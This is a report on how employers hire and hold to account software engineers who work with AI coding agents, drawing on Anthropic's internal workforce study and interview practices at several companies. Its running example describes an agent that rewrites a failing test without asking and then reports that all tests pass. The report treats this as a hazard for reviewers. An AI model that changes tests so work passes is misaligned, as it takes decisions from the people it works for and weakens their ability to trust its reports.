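# Hiring, training and holding to account software engineers who work with AI coding assistants

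## How AI agents changed the engineer's job

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs, usually in teams and on code that someone else started. An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that helps with that work, from finishing a half-typed line to writing and testing a whole feature. The most capable assistants, called coding agents, carry out a task in many steps. They read files, edit code and run commands on their own, then return a result. Agents now write much of the code that engineers ship. Employers who used to hire largely for the ability to write code must now decide what to hire for instead, how newcomers will learn the trade, how much of the agents' output a person must check, and who is responsible when it fails.

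### The path of a software change

Most professional programming consists of small changes to existing programs. Suppose customers of an online shop discover that they can use the same discount code twice. Someone records the problem as a task, and an engineer takes it on. The engineer finds the code that handles discounts and edits it in a private copy of the program, so that unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The engineer then runs the team's existing tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should, and adds a test for the double discount. The new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

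When the change works, the engineer saves it as a commit, a set of edits recorded in the version history with an author's name and a message. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code. The pull request displays a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after the change. At many companies, an automatic service then runs all the tests again. A colleague reviews the diff, asks for corrections and approves it. The team merges the change and releases it, often to a small fraction of customers first, and reverses it if errors increase.

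Engineers who worked this way more or less understood their own changes, because they could not have written them otherwise. Reviewers could rely on that understanding, and they could keep up because a colleague rarely wrote code faster than they could read it.

### Completion, chat and agents

With line completion, the model suggests the next few words or lines in the editor as the engineer types, and the engineer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. Each suggestion is short enough to judge in a second or two. A chat assistant produces larger pieces of code. The engineer describes a problem and gets back a function or an explanation. A basic chat assistant has no direct access to the program, so the engineer copies the code across, runs it, and pastes any error message into the chat for another attempt.

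An agent needs a harness, the program around the model that supplies its context and runs its commands. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness carries it out and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next action. This loop continues for minutes or hours until the model produces a final answer or a question. Nobody has to copy text to or from the model or watch it work. The engineer receives a finished diff and a summary of the work, both written by the agent.

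### An ordinary session

A session is one continuous piece of work that a person and an agent do together, from the first instruction to the result. A session for the discount code might go like this:

The engineer first decides what counts as correct. The task description doesn't cover whether a customer may combine two different discount codes, or whether cancelling an order makes a code usable again. The engineer adds these decisions to the instruction and tells the agent not to change the software that handles payments. The agent then searches the program, reads a dozen files and finds the fault. The shop checks a discount code when the customer types it in but not again at checkout, so a customer with two browser windows open can pass the check in both and use the code twice. The agent offers two possible repairs, and the engineer picks the one that makes the database reject a second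 use.

Next the agent edits four files, writes a new test and runs all the tests. One old test fails because it expects a particular code to work repeatedly. The agent can make it pass by exempting that code from the new rule or by changing the test. The right choice depends on whether the shop still gives its staff a reusable code, which may not be recorded in the files. The agent may stop and ask, or it may rewrite the test and report, truthfully, that all tests pass. If it rewrites the test without asking, it has made a decision that belonged to a person, and the only trace is a few changed lines in a test file.

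The agent does nearly all the typing, including drafting the commit message and the pull request. The engineer reads the diff, decides whether the tests are sufficient evidence, and puts their name to the change. A colleague then reviews it, and the team chooses when to release it.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

A single session of this kind leaves the engineer idle for long stretches, so engineers start several at once. The fullest account of how this affects a workforce is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), from the company that makes the Claude models. It combines employment records, logs of AI use, counts of work done in different jobs, staff surveys, Slack traffic, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean guide to the study's measures, points out that Anthropic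 released only aggregate figures. Nobody outside the company can therefore rerun the analysis.

The best-known figure in Anthropic's report on its internal work is that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one. Agent hours are the total running time of sessions that employees started and directed, including any helper agents those sessions launched. The total excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter pauses. Three agents that run for one hour count as three hours, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 explains in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), and six times the hours does not mean six times the output. Human hours are head count multiplied by a 40-hour week, so the true ratio is lower if people work longer.

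Engineers were making about five times as many commits each as in December 2025. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and a company growing that fast might produce more code per person for reasons other than agents. To separate the effect of agents, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not, dating each person's adoption from the first month with at least five agent sessions. It controlled for each engineer's usual output and for anything that affected everyone in a given month. After adoption, engineers' output rose relative to their colleagues' over the same period, and the increase was large and statistically significant. The study cautions that adoption was not random. An engineer who started using agents in the month a big new project began would show the same pattern.

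They also checked whether using agents lowered code quality. They compared code that an agent wrote with code that the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and directory, measuring how much of each disappeared within 90 days and how often someone reversed it. They found no significant difference. This is better evidence than a count of commits, but it doesn't prove that the agents' code is as good. Code can survive for 90 days because nobody has looked at it since, and engineers may keep the hard parts for themselves, which would bias the comparison in the agents' favor.

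### Managing agents as a job

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to reply. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of the work. An engineer in the study compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. The engineer has to work out which requests matter, with little help from the agents.

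Employees responded by creating standing instructions, dashboards, specifications for runs with many agents, and arrangements for one agent to review another, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". One engineer gave a team of agents a performance review, and another had an assistant sift the requests from the other agents. Meta-work grew from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a long Chinese account of the findings by 腾讯科技. The share comes from an automatic classifier run on 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, and it measures sessions rather than working time.

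The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Part of the increase is normal for any company that triples in size. Quiroz-Gutierrez also sees it as a sign that people now spend more of their time coordinating and making decisions while agents do the repetitive coding.

### Fewer juniors, and different qualities

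Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. The teams that used Claude most began talking about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, as people found they could hand it routine coding and bug-hunting. By April, the engineering and research teams had given lower-level hiring less priority. When Anthropic surveyed its managers that month, roughly one in three of those in machine learning, and one in five of those in software, reported that AI had reduced their hiring.

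*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) stresses that these figures are shares, and technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. The published figures suggest that the number of juniors grew too. If Anthropic tripled in size while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total, and juniors from 21% to 14% of technical staff, then it ended up with roughly 80% more junior technical staff. This estimate is loose because the periods do not match exactly, but it is unlikely that the number of juniors fell.

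AI is likely part of the reason the junior share fell. A company that has become famous can choose more experienced people, and that alone would lower the share. But in Anthropic's non-technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of both staff and hires, and junior numbers grew more slowly in the roles with the most complex use of Claude. What the managers said also supports AI as a partial cause, but most of those surveyed did not report hiring less because of it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

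The qualities that interviewers write about have shifted too. Wilmers and colleagues ran a classifier over the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. In technical roles, autonomy and judgement came up more often, while knowledge of particular technical fields and skill at implementation came up less. The share of assessments mentioning skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15% in technical roles, and from 7% to 28% in non-technical ones. One hiring manager expected models to stay better in some fields than in others, and wanted people who could move between fields accordingly. These findings are evidence of what interviewers value, but scorecards from successful candidates alone can't establish whether people who score well on autonomy and judgement go on to manage agents better.

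### The critics, and other employers

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about complex systems and software incidents, assesses the study using cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s. The field's central idea is that new automation gives people different work rather than less of it, and Hochstein finds the study entirely consistent with that. He objects that the study treats human attention as the bottleneck without asking whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The criticism is fair, because the time an agent spends waiting for an answer is a loss only if the work it would have done was worth having, and neither hours nor commits can show that.

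Hochstein also asks where senior engineers will come from. Juniors have traditionally done the well-defined tasks that agents now do, and if companies stop hiring them, the supply of people with judgement eventually runs out. Wilmers and colleagues list what Anthropic does for existing staff, including share ownership, early warning of jobs at risk and moves to new roles, but acknowledge that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires." Anthropic's earlier research on its staff found that some already worry that fast, easy output leaves them little time to learn.

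It is doubtful how far the findings apply to a bank or a hospital. Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy, according to the study, because it has rebuilt its work around AI, but that also makes it unusual. Its staff build the tool they are using, and one described an "eternal pressure" to apply it to everything, so heavy use there partly reflects the company's expectations. They also expect more of AI than other American workers do. A companion survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). In it, Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of 75% of their work in four years. 爱范儿 gives the corresponding figure for ordinary American workers as 28%.

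Anthropic also has a commercial stake in these findings. Writing about an earlier study, Axios remarked in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the company gains users and investors by presenting its technology as revolutionary. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026), about a month after the employment study came out. The counts may well be accurate, but an ordinary employer should probably treat them as the high end of how much agents have changed a workforce so far.

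Figures from elsewhere point to a slower and more uneven change:

- Three-quarters of the companies working with Claude used it to hand over entire tasks, including coding, according to Semafor, in *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). That was in September 2025, before most of the growth at Anthropic, and it covers only firms that had already chosen to buy the product.
- Language models could in theory perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, on an estimate that Anthropic cites. Measured use in most sectors was only a fraction of what was feasible, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.
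- Unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations most exposed to AI, TechInformed reported of the same research, though there was tentative evidence of slower hiring into them at ages 22 to 25.

Peter McCrory, who co-wrote both this research and the employment study, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole in July 2026. Fortune (2026) contrasted his analysis that month with his chief executive's warnings of lasting job losses. Most of these numbers are also based on Anthropic's data, so they are a weaker check on the study than an independent survey of employers would be.

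Even without Anthropic's ratios, an employer with one engineer and one agent can run into the problem of the rewritten test. Employers have to decide whom to hire when agents do most of the typing and the judgement they want is hard to see in an interview. They also have to decide what a person must check when a team of agents can produce more in a week than an engineer could read, and what to record now that the name on a commit no longer shows who or what made the choices in it.

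## Choosing which skills to test and whether to allow AI

Before writing interview questions, an employer has to decide which skills the job needs and whether candidates may use an AI coding assistant when tested on them. It makes sense to choose the skills first, because an assistant can supply some of them for the candidate almost completely and others hardly at all.

### From the job to a list of skills

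Recent work is a better starting point than old job descriptions, many of which date from a time when engineers typed their own code. The hiring team can pick about a dozen finished tasks, including a few that went badly, and write down what the agent did and what a person had to decide in each. In the discount-code session, the engineer decided what counted as correct, kept the agent away from the payment software, chose between two repairs, and needed to notice a rewritten test. That task called for problem framing, clear instructions, some system design and verification, but not typing code. A task that went badly might add debugging to the list, if the agent's first three guesses were wrong and nobody on the team could find the cause without the agent.

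The team can then drop any skill a new hire would learn in the first few weeks, such as using a particular agent's commands, and work out how to observe the rest. Most engineering jobs need the following eight skills, in varying proportions.

| Skill | What an employer can observe | Can AI supply it for the candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Questions the candidate asks before starting, and whether they say what would count as done | Partly. An assistant can suggest good questions but doesn't know the answers that depend on the business |
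| System design | How the candidate chooses between two workable designs, and what would change their mind | Largely, if the problem is standard and fully described. Less so when the interviewer changes a requirement halfway through |
| Giving instructions and context | The instructions themselves: limits, relevant files, examples of correct behavior | Only the wording. The candidate has to know what the agent needs to be told |
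| Reading unfamiliar code | Whether the candidate can predict what a piece of code will do with a given input | Yes, in seconds |
| Verification | Which checks the candidate runs, and whether they look at what the tests actually test | Partly. An assistant can write and run tests, but somebody must judge whether they cover what matters |
| Debugging | The order in which the candidate rules out causes, and what they do when the first repair fails | Often, when the cause is in the code. Less often when it lies outside the files |
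| Explaining decisions | Answers to follow-up questions about the candidate's own work | In writing, yes. Face to face, much less |
| Unaided coding | A small working program, written under supervision | Completely |

A job may still need a skill that AI can supply in an interview. A take-home test of code reading no longer works, because an assistant can explain an unfamiliar file to the candidate in seconds, but engineers still have to read code when an agent's explanation is wrong. It makes sense to stop testing a skill only once agents do it reliably at work, and an assistant's success on a take-home test isn't enough to show that.

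A small survey gives some idea of how employers weigh these skills. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked 56 university educators in 17 countries and 24 people in 10 countries who hire software engineers about the same twelve skills. Every hiring professional who answered rated critical evaluation of AI output very or extremely important for entry-level engineers. The share was 96% for responsible and effective use of AI tools, 79% for breaking a problem into parts, and 48% for documentation, which came last.

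The answers about where recent graduates fall short are more useful for designing a test, because there is little point in testing what nearly every candidate can do. Of the hiring professionals who answered, 67% saw a significant gap in code review, 61% in debugging and 59% in evaluating AI output. Only about a third saw one in writing code. Educators were more optimistic, with only 23% rating their graduates weak at code review. The figures are rough, since the researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, and 67% seems to mean 12 people out of 18. Still, they suggest that an employer with one hour to test a graduate would learn more by having them review and fix code than by having them write it.

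### How much programming skill still matters

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides better evidence on what people contribute to a session. The company analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions that some 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and credited each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

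The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Expertise here depends on the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert, even if they have never programmed.

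Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person got what they set out to get and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Sessions rated novice met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices rescued 4% of sessions and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject and the month.

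Working as a programmer made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though perhaps only because managers are more likely to confirm in the chat that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

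This is too little evidence for an employer to hire people for their knowledge of the business and ignore programming skill. People chose their own tasks, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts isn't comparable to a change in a bank's payment system. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards. The session in which the agent rewrote the discount-code test and truthfully reported that all tests passed would probably have counted as a verified success. Programming knowledge should help most in catching that kind of error, which this measure of success can't detect.

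Part of the link between expertise and success may also be circular. Someone who asks for thorough tests looks more expert to the model, and any passing tests then appear in the transcript as evidence of success.

Even taken at face value, the finding is a reason to test software knowledge when hiring software engineers, because their domain is usually the software itself, including how its parts fit together, how it stores data and how it tends to fail. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and the difference beyond that was modest, so a pass mark on the fundamentals seems more sensible than ranking candidates by how quickly or elegantly they code. The argument that engineers must learn to manage and audit AI output has better support from the study on managing than on auditing. The study found that people who direct agents knowledgeably finish more of what they start, but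 it did not measure how many faults they catch.

### Employers that forbid AI

Employers either ban AI in a technical interview, make it optional, or require it. An interview is "AI-allowed" if AI is optional or required. Many companies apply different rules at different stages.

Jane Street, a trading firm, still runs most of its coding rounds without AI, although most of its engineers use language models every day. Its *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published in November 2026, explains that interviewers want to watch how a candidate solves a problem, structures the work and communicates. The firm doesn't think it needs a language model to find people with good instincts for building software. Because some candidates have little experience with these tools, it doesn't require an elaborate method for working with agents.

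But Jane Street thinks the job has changed enough that its interviews should change too. In summer 2026 it began testing new rounds with some campus candidates. These rounds involve less code-writing and more software design, judging the quality and intention of code, and producing code with a language model. The firm has deliberately kept the details vague because it expects the formats to change.

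Other employers object to AI mainly out of concern for honesty. Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* allow candidates to use it to format a résumé, proofread and practice for interviews. In assessments and interviews, candidates may use it only when the company specifically instructs them to.

A ban is hard to enforce when candidates work at home. Jeff Spector, co-founder of Karat, which helps companies conduct technical interviews, told GeekWire about a technology leader who suspected that 80% of candidates used language models on early coding tests despite being told not to. That figure is a second-hand guess from someone who sells interviewing services, but even a much lower rate would be a serious problem, because honest candidates would be competing against people using AI. Many employers have responded by supervising the test. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the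 job site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test as part of the initial application. Around 70% had moved such tests to proctored or in-person sessions to prevent AI use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

### What Amazon actually bans

Amazon's guidelines ask candidates not to use generative AI in an interview "unless explicitly permitted" and say that breaking the rule may lead to disqualification. Amazon shared the guidelines with its recruiters in early 2025. Business Insider first reported them, and Burleigh (2025) quotes them in *Goldman Sachs wants students to stop using ChatGPT in job interviews*. Amazon's reason was that the tools give an unfair advantage and hide what a person can really do. A spokesperson confirmed the substance to GeekWire, saying that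 candidates must, where applicable, acknowledge that they won't use unauthorized tools.

According to its page about AI in hiring, Amazon now gives candidates an interactive AI assistant on a coding platform for technical assessments at one stage, because its engineers use such tools every day. But in *SDE II Interview Prep*, a guide for applicants to one grade of engineering job, Amazon tells candidates to expect to write syntactically correct code and suggests practising without the usual programming editor. The guide does not mention AI. Amazon therefore does not ban AI at every stage, but a candidate could be given an assistant in one round and disqualified for opening one in the next.

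### Employers that allow or require it

The design-software company Canva went further and told candidates for backend, frontend and machine-learning jobs that it expects them to use AI. Newton, in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, explains that the company had tried its old computer-science questions on AI assistants, which produced correct, well-documented answers in seconds, often without a follow-up prompt. Candidates were already using such tools secretly, and Canva preferred to see how they used them than to try to catch them. It replaced the old screening round, which might have used a well-known programming exercise, with longer, vaguer problems. It may now ask candidates for a system to control takeoffs and landings at a busy airport.

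Some of Canva's engineers feared that the company was giving up rigor for what one called "vibe-coding sessions". Newton answers that candidates still need technical depth and must take responsibility for all the code they submit, including code the AI wrote. In the pilot, the strongest candidates asked about requirements, gave the AI well-defined tasks, and found and fixed its mistakes. Candidates with little AI experience often struggled. Newton attributes this to a lack of judgement about how to guide the tools, but it could also be a lack of practice. Canva now tells candidates in advance and recommends that they practise, which helps, but someone who has used an agent daily for a year will still have an advantage over an equally good engineer whose employer forbids them. Newton says the new interviews predict performance well, but gives no figures.

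Canva and Jane Street disagree mainly about whether to hire for skill with AI. Canva considers it essential from the start, while Jane Street bets that engineers with good general ability will learn it on the job. Neither has published results that would settle the matter, but Jane Street's approach seems safer for hiring graduates, and Canva's for hiring experienced people who must be productive within weeks.

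Half of the hiring professionals in the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues let candidates use AI in technical interviews. Those who did mostly gave the same reason as Canva, that the tools are part of the job. Some wanted to see how candidates write prompts and whether they review the output, and one asked questions so open-ended that AI gave no clear advantage. Those who forbade AI wanted to see candidates' baseline skills without help, or had not yet updated their questions. Only a third worked for organisations with an official policy, so in many companies the rule may depend on who conducts the interview.

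Candidates are harder to compare when AI is optional. One may use an expensive agent, another a free chat assistant, and a third may use neither for fear of looking weak. Employers can avoid most of this problem by giving everyone the same assistant, as Amazon does in its assessments.

### One team at Anthropic

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews. He writes in *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) that small coding challenges used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams. Claude is now better at them, he says, and his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. He has not settled on a replacement, but according to TechSpot he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking, and has asked other managers for better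 ideas. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents.

Rieseberg wrote that the coding interview is dead "at least for my team", but some of the coverage left out that qualification. Qué!'s *Anthropic deja de pedir programación en las entrevistas* (2026) says in its headline that Anthropic has stopped asking for programming in interviews, and its summary wrongly calls Rieseberg the company's head of engineering. *Un responsable technique d'Anthropic déclare que l'entretien de programmation est mort*, on the French site Developpez.com, wrongly calls him the head of recruitment and suggests that the company is about to abandon coding tests. As TechSpot points out, Anthropic's default rule still forbids applicants from using Claude in live interviews and take-home tests, and people applying to other teams will probably still have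 to code.

His argument also has a gap, because the engineers he is thinking of presumably passed a coding interview to join. He has mostly seen the difference between good and very good scores, and he can't know how people who failed would have done in the job. Portfolios have weaknesses too. An agent can build an attractive prototype over a weekend, and the finished product doesn't show which ideas came from the candidate. Portfolios also favor people with free time. Asking candidates what they decided, rejected and changed would fix some of this, but then the employer would be judging them mostly on the conversation rather than the portfolio.

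### Telling real skill from assisted skill

Whatever the rule on AI, interviewers aren't confident that they can separate genuine skill from AI-assisted work. Of the hiring professionals whom Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed, only 27% (about six people) are very or extremely confident that their interviews do this, and 36% are slightly confident or not at all confident. Most (58%) often or always ask candidates about their experience with AI, but that question is easy to ask and easy to prepare for, so it probably adds little to their confidence.

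Three-quarters of respondents say that AI has made candidates harder to assess. The most common complaint is about candidates who present well but lack the skills to match. One respondent described candidates who used AI to prepare thoroughly for the interview and turned out to be less skilled once hired. Another often suspected that AI had generated an answer but couldn't prove it. A third respondent could easily spot weak candidates but had trouble telling strong candidates from those who only seemed strong. Confusing those last two groups is the more expensive mistake for an employer about to make an offer. Others mentioned candidates who can't explain their approach without AI, the difficulty of enforcing a ban, and the variety of tools.

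The interviewers who reported fewer problems had mostly stopped relying on finished work. They questioned candidates live about what they had done, or moved the discussion toward system design and critical thinking. Universities have made a similar change, and 84% of the educators had introduced or increased oral exams and interviews. A live conversation tests the candidate's explanation as well as the code, and it remains useful whether or not the candidate had help.

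### Matching the rule to the job

Employers will usually do better to decide separately for each interview round whether to allow AI. For a product engineer who will spend most of the day directing agents, the main round should require AI, and the employer should supply the assistant and let candidates try it beforehand. Part of the interview should still take place without AI, so that candidates have to explain the result from their own understanding.

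Employers hiring engineers to maintain payment systems, medical software or other code where mistakes have serious consequences need people who can tell when an agent is wrong. Besides a round that allows AI, they should include a supervised round of reading and debugging code without it. Writing code from memory matters less, though a short exercise can screen out people who can't program at all.

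Graduates should face a similar unaided round, and employers shouldn't hold limited AI experience against them. Mahmoud and colleagues note that many degree programs restrict AI in assessments and few explicitly teach students to use it. A graduate's fluency with AI may therefore reflect what their university allowed. A team that works on an isolated network without AI tools has the simplest case for forbidding them throughout.

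Specialist jobs are harder to test for. Anthropic's performance engineers, who make its models run faster, have screened applicants with a take-home test since early 2024, and more than 1,000 candidates have completed it. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 beat most human applicants within the same time limit. TechSpot adds that the second version of the test worked until Opus 4.5 matched even the strongest candidates, and that the third uses odd puzzles that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve. Stronger models have come out since. An employer that wants to measure what a specialist adds beyond what AI can do alone should expect to rerun its test on every new model, and to replace the test when a model's unaided score gets close to the pass mark.

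## Building an interview task for candidates who use AI

In an interview that allows AI, a candidate can give the assistant the whole task and submit its output. If that is enough to pass, the interview has tested the assistant rather than the candidate. Employers can prevent this by building the task around a problem the assistant can't solve alone, such as a decision that depends on facts outside the files, and by questioning the candidate about the result. Five formats are common, and an interviewer can combine two of them in an hour.

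### Reading and repairing existing code

The candidate gets a short program with a bug, its tests, and a description of what it should do. They find the cause of a failure, fix it, and show that the fix works. The interviewer can see whether the candidate reads the code first and tests a theory about the cause, or tries one suggested fix after another until the error message disappears.

Google planned to pilot this format in the second half of 2026 for junior and mid-level jobs on some US teams, with its own Gemini model as the assistant. Candidates look for bugs in existing code and improve its performance, according to *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report on an internal document. Interviewers assess how candidates write prompts, validate the output and debug.

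Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), a guide for job applicants, describes a debugging exercise that Google already ran without AI. A candidate for an engineering manager's job received more than 200 lines of code in a shared document, with syntax errors, badly chosen names and mistakes in logic. The candidate had 45 minutes to comment on the problems and fix them by hand, without being able to run the code. Adding Gemini would ruin this exercise, because the model will probably fix most of those faults in a single reply. The format still works when the cause lies outside the code, for example in a server setting or unusual data, or when two repairs are plausible but only one suits the business.

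### Reviewing a change that AI wrote

In this exercise, the candidate gets a pull request, the agent's summary of it, and the original task, and decides whether to approve the change. Good candidates compare the diff with the task and check the claims in the summary, while weaker ones comment on style.

GitLab, whose product hosts code and code reviews, has long used a review exercise in its technical interviews. Assistants can now find "90–99% of common code issues" in such exercises and write the explanations and fixes too, according to the charter of GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*. GitLab doesn't explain the figure, which covers only common issues, but few candidates would find 90% of those unaided. In April 2026 the group proposed to keep the review as a written exercise before the interview, because GitLab's staff communicate largely through comments on code. It also proposed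 adding two live rounds of about an hour each. The written exercise will probably still be the weakest part, because an assistant can write polite, clear comments as easily as it can find bugs.

Ewing (2026), in *Is Anthropic's 'Cheating' Scandal the End of the Coding Interview?*, recommends an "audit interview". The employer gives the candidate working AI-written code, says it will fail in production at scale, and asks why. In Ewing's example, a script loads a whole data file into memory, so a large enough file will crash it. Ewing would let candidates use ChatGPT or Claude, but a current model would probably identify this fault immediately, because it is a textbook fault and the question hints at it.

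Interviewers learn more by giving no hint and asking candidates which problems matter. An assistant may list fifteen, but the candidate has to ask how large the company's files get to know whether the memory problem is serious.

### Extending a larger codebase

In the third format, the candidate adds a feature to a project with many files. Meta has used it since October 2025 in place of one of its two onsite coding rounds. *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*, which King based on conversations with candidates, describes a 60-minute round in which the interviewer spends the first five or six minutes showing the candidate around the files. The candidate then finds and fixes a bug, writes the main feature (often 120 lines or more), and makes it work on much larger inputs. One bug was a limit that stopped a maze search after 10,000 steps. The right fix was to make the program record where it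 had already been so that it couldn't go in circles.

Candidates who did well told the assistant which method to use and asked for one small piece at a time. One candidate who immediately recognized the problem finished in 40 minutes. Several who ran out of time in the last phase still got offers.

Meta's assistant can read the project but can't edit it, so candidates have to paste in or type every change. Several told King that the assistant was much less helpful in the interview than in the practice environment, and that it left out the bugs when asked to describe the code. They suspect that Meta instructs it to give less help, though others noticed no difference. A weakened assistant would keep the task difficult, but it would also test candidates on a worse tool than they will have at work. Giving candidates a harder task and a normal assistant seems fairer.

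The rules aren't consistent either. Some interviewers forbid AI while the candidate looks for the bug, and others let the candidate decide. Meta's preparation material describes AI as optional and irrelevant to the outcome, but Wahome, in *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)*, thinks using it well gives candidates an advantage. A source inside Meta told King that candidates "should use AI, but need to show you understand the code." An employer should settle its rules on AI use before the first interview.

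One of GitLab's proposed rounds is similar, except that candidates use GitLab's assistant, Duo, to explore an unfamiliar codebase and produce a change that is ready to merge. A coding agent can do all of that by itself if the feature is well described and resembles others in the project. The employer can make the task harder by choosing a feature that conflicts with existing behavior, so that the candidate has to decide which behavior should change.

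### Building from a vague request

The task may also give the candidate very little information. Interviewers at Google gave a new graduate one sentence, asking how many lines a piece of text would fill at a given width, and said nothing more. The graduate told Exponent that the interviewers hardly cared about the solution and wanted to see what questions the candidate would ask before coding. The graduate started coding too quickly and needed a hint.

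Canva applies the same idea to a larger task, asking candidates for an airport control system. In *AI Interview Success*, Canva interviewer Hörnlund (2025) describes strong candidates who clarify the scope and sketch a design before generating any code, and who can explain every decision afterwards. Other candidates show off advanced prompting and lose sight of the task, accept code too quickly because they want to finish as many features as possible, or hand the whole job to the AI.

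A vague task isn't enough to test a candidate, because a strong model can make reasonable assumptions and build the whole system, or write good questions for the candidate to read aloud. The interviewer therefore needs a few facts that would change the design, such as a runway that closes at night, and should reveal them only when the candidate asks.

In *A proposal*, on the blog Seldo (2026), Laurie Voss suggests having an AI play the customer in interviews for junior jobs. Candidates would use a second AI to build the product, and the employer would see who works out what to build. Voss wants to test "product sense", which includes noticing constraints that customers don't mention and questioning requests for the wrong thing. An AI customer has an advantage over a vague brief. The AI that builds the product doesn't know what the customer knows, so the candidate has to get that information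 from the customer and pass it on. An AI customer also doesn't take up an engineer's time, and it leaves a transcript of the candidate's questions.

Voss also argues that every candidate should get the same interview. An AI customer helps only if it behaves the same way each time, but it may invent a requirement for one candidate or reveal everything to another who asks for a complete list. The employer should write down what the customer knows, then test whether one lazy question gets it to reveal everything. *How to Hire AI Engineers When Everyone Is Cheating With AI* (Glenfield, 2025) describes a related idea that was already on sale that year, simulations in which AI agents play the candidate's teammates.

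### A take-home test followed by live questions

In a take-home test, candidates have a few hours to work unobserved with their own tools. They submit the code and, ideally, a transcript of their work with the AI. They then explain and change the code in a live conversation. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, 2026) reports that Cisco ThousandEyes switched to take-home challenges after AI made its coding rounds ineffective in 2025.

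The conversation is essential because an agent can often do the whole take-home part. Jenney (2026), in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, recalls interviews at an AI startup that allowed unlimited AI use. One candidate with a correct solution couldn't explain its first line, and about 20% of the candidates couldn't explain how their solutions worked.

Transcripts of candidates' conversations with the AI also help. The World Bank department that hires research assistants plans to ask for them and to grade how candidates used and corrected the AI, according to the bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*. But candidates can edit a transcript or have a second, unrecorded conversation elsewhere, so a transcript is more useful as a source of questions than as proof of how they worked.

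### Why Anthropic kept redesigning its test

Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, now in its third version, shows how quickly models can catch up. Tristan Hume, who designed it, wanted a task that resembled the job and had enough depth that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip and were scored on how few clock cycles it took. Anthropic explicitly allowed them to use AI, though Ewing calls this cheating in an article about the test.

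By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the whole test to Claude Code. After Claude Opus 4 beat the first version, Hume found the point where the model began to struggle and started the second version there. The new starting program took 18,532 cycles, down from 147,734, according to the test's documentation on Mintlify, and the time limit fell from four hours to two.

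Claude Opus 4.5 reached the new pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it seemed to have hit a limit on how fast the chip could move data. Most people concluded the same. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit and within two hours matched the best human score, about 1,790 cycles.

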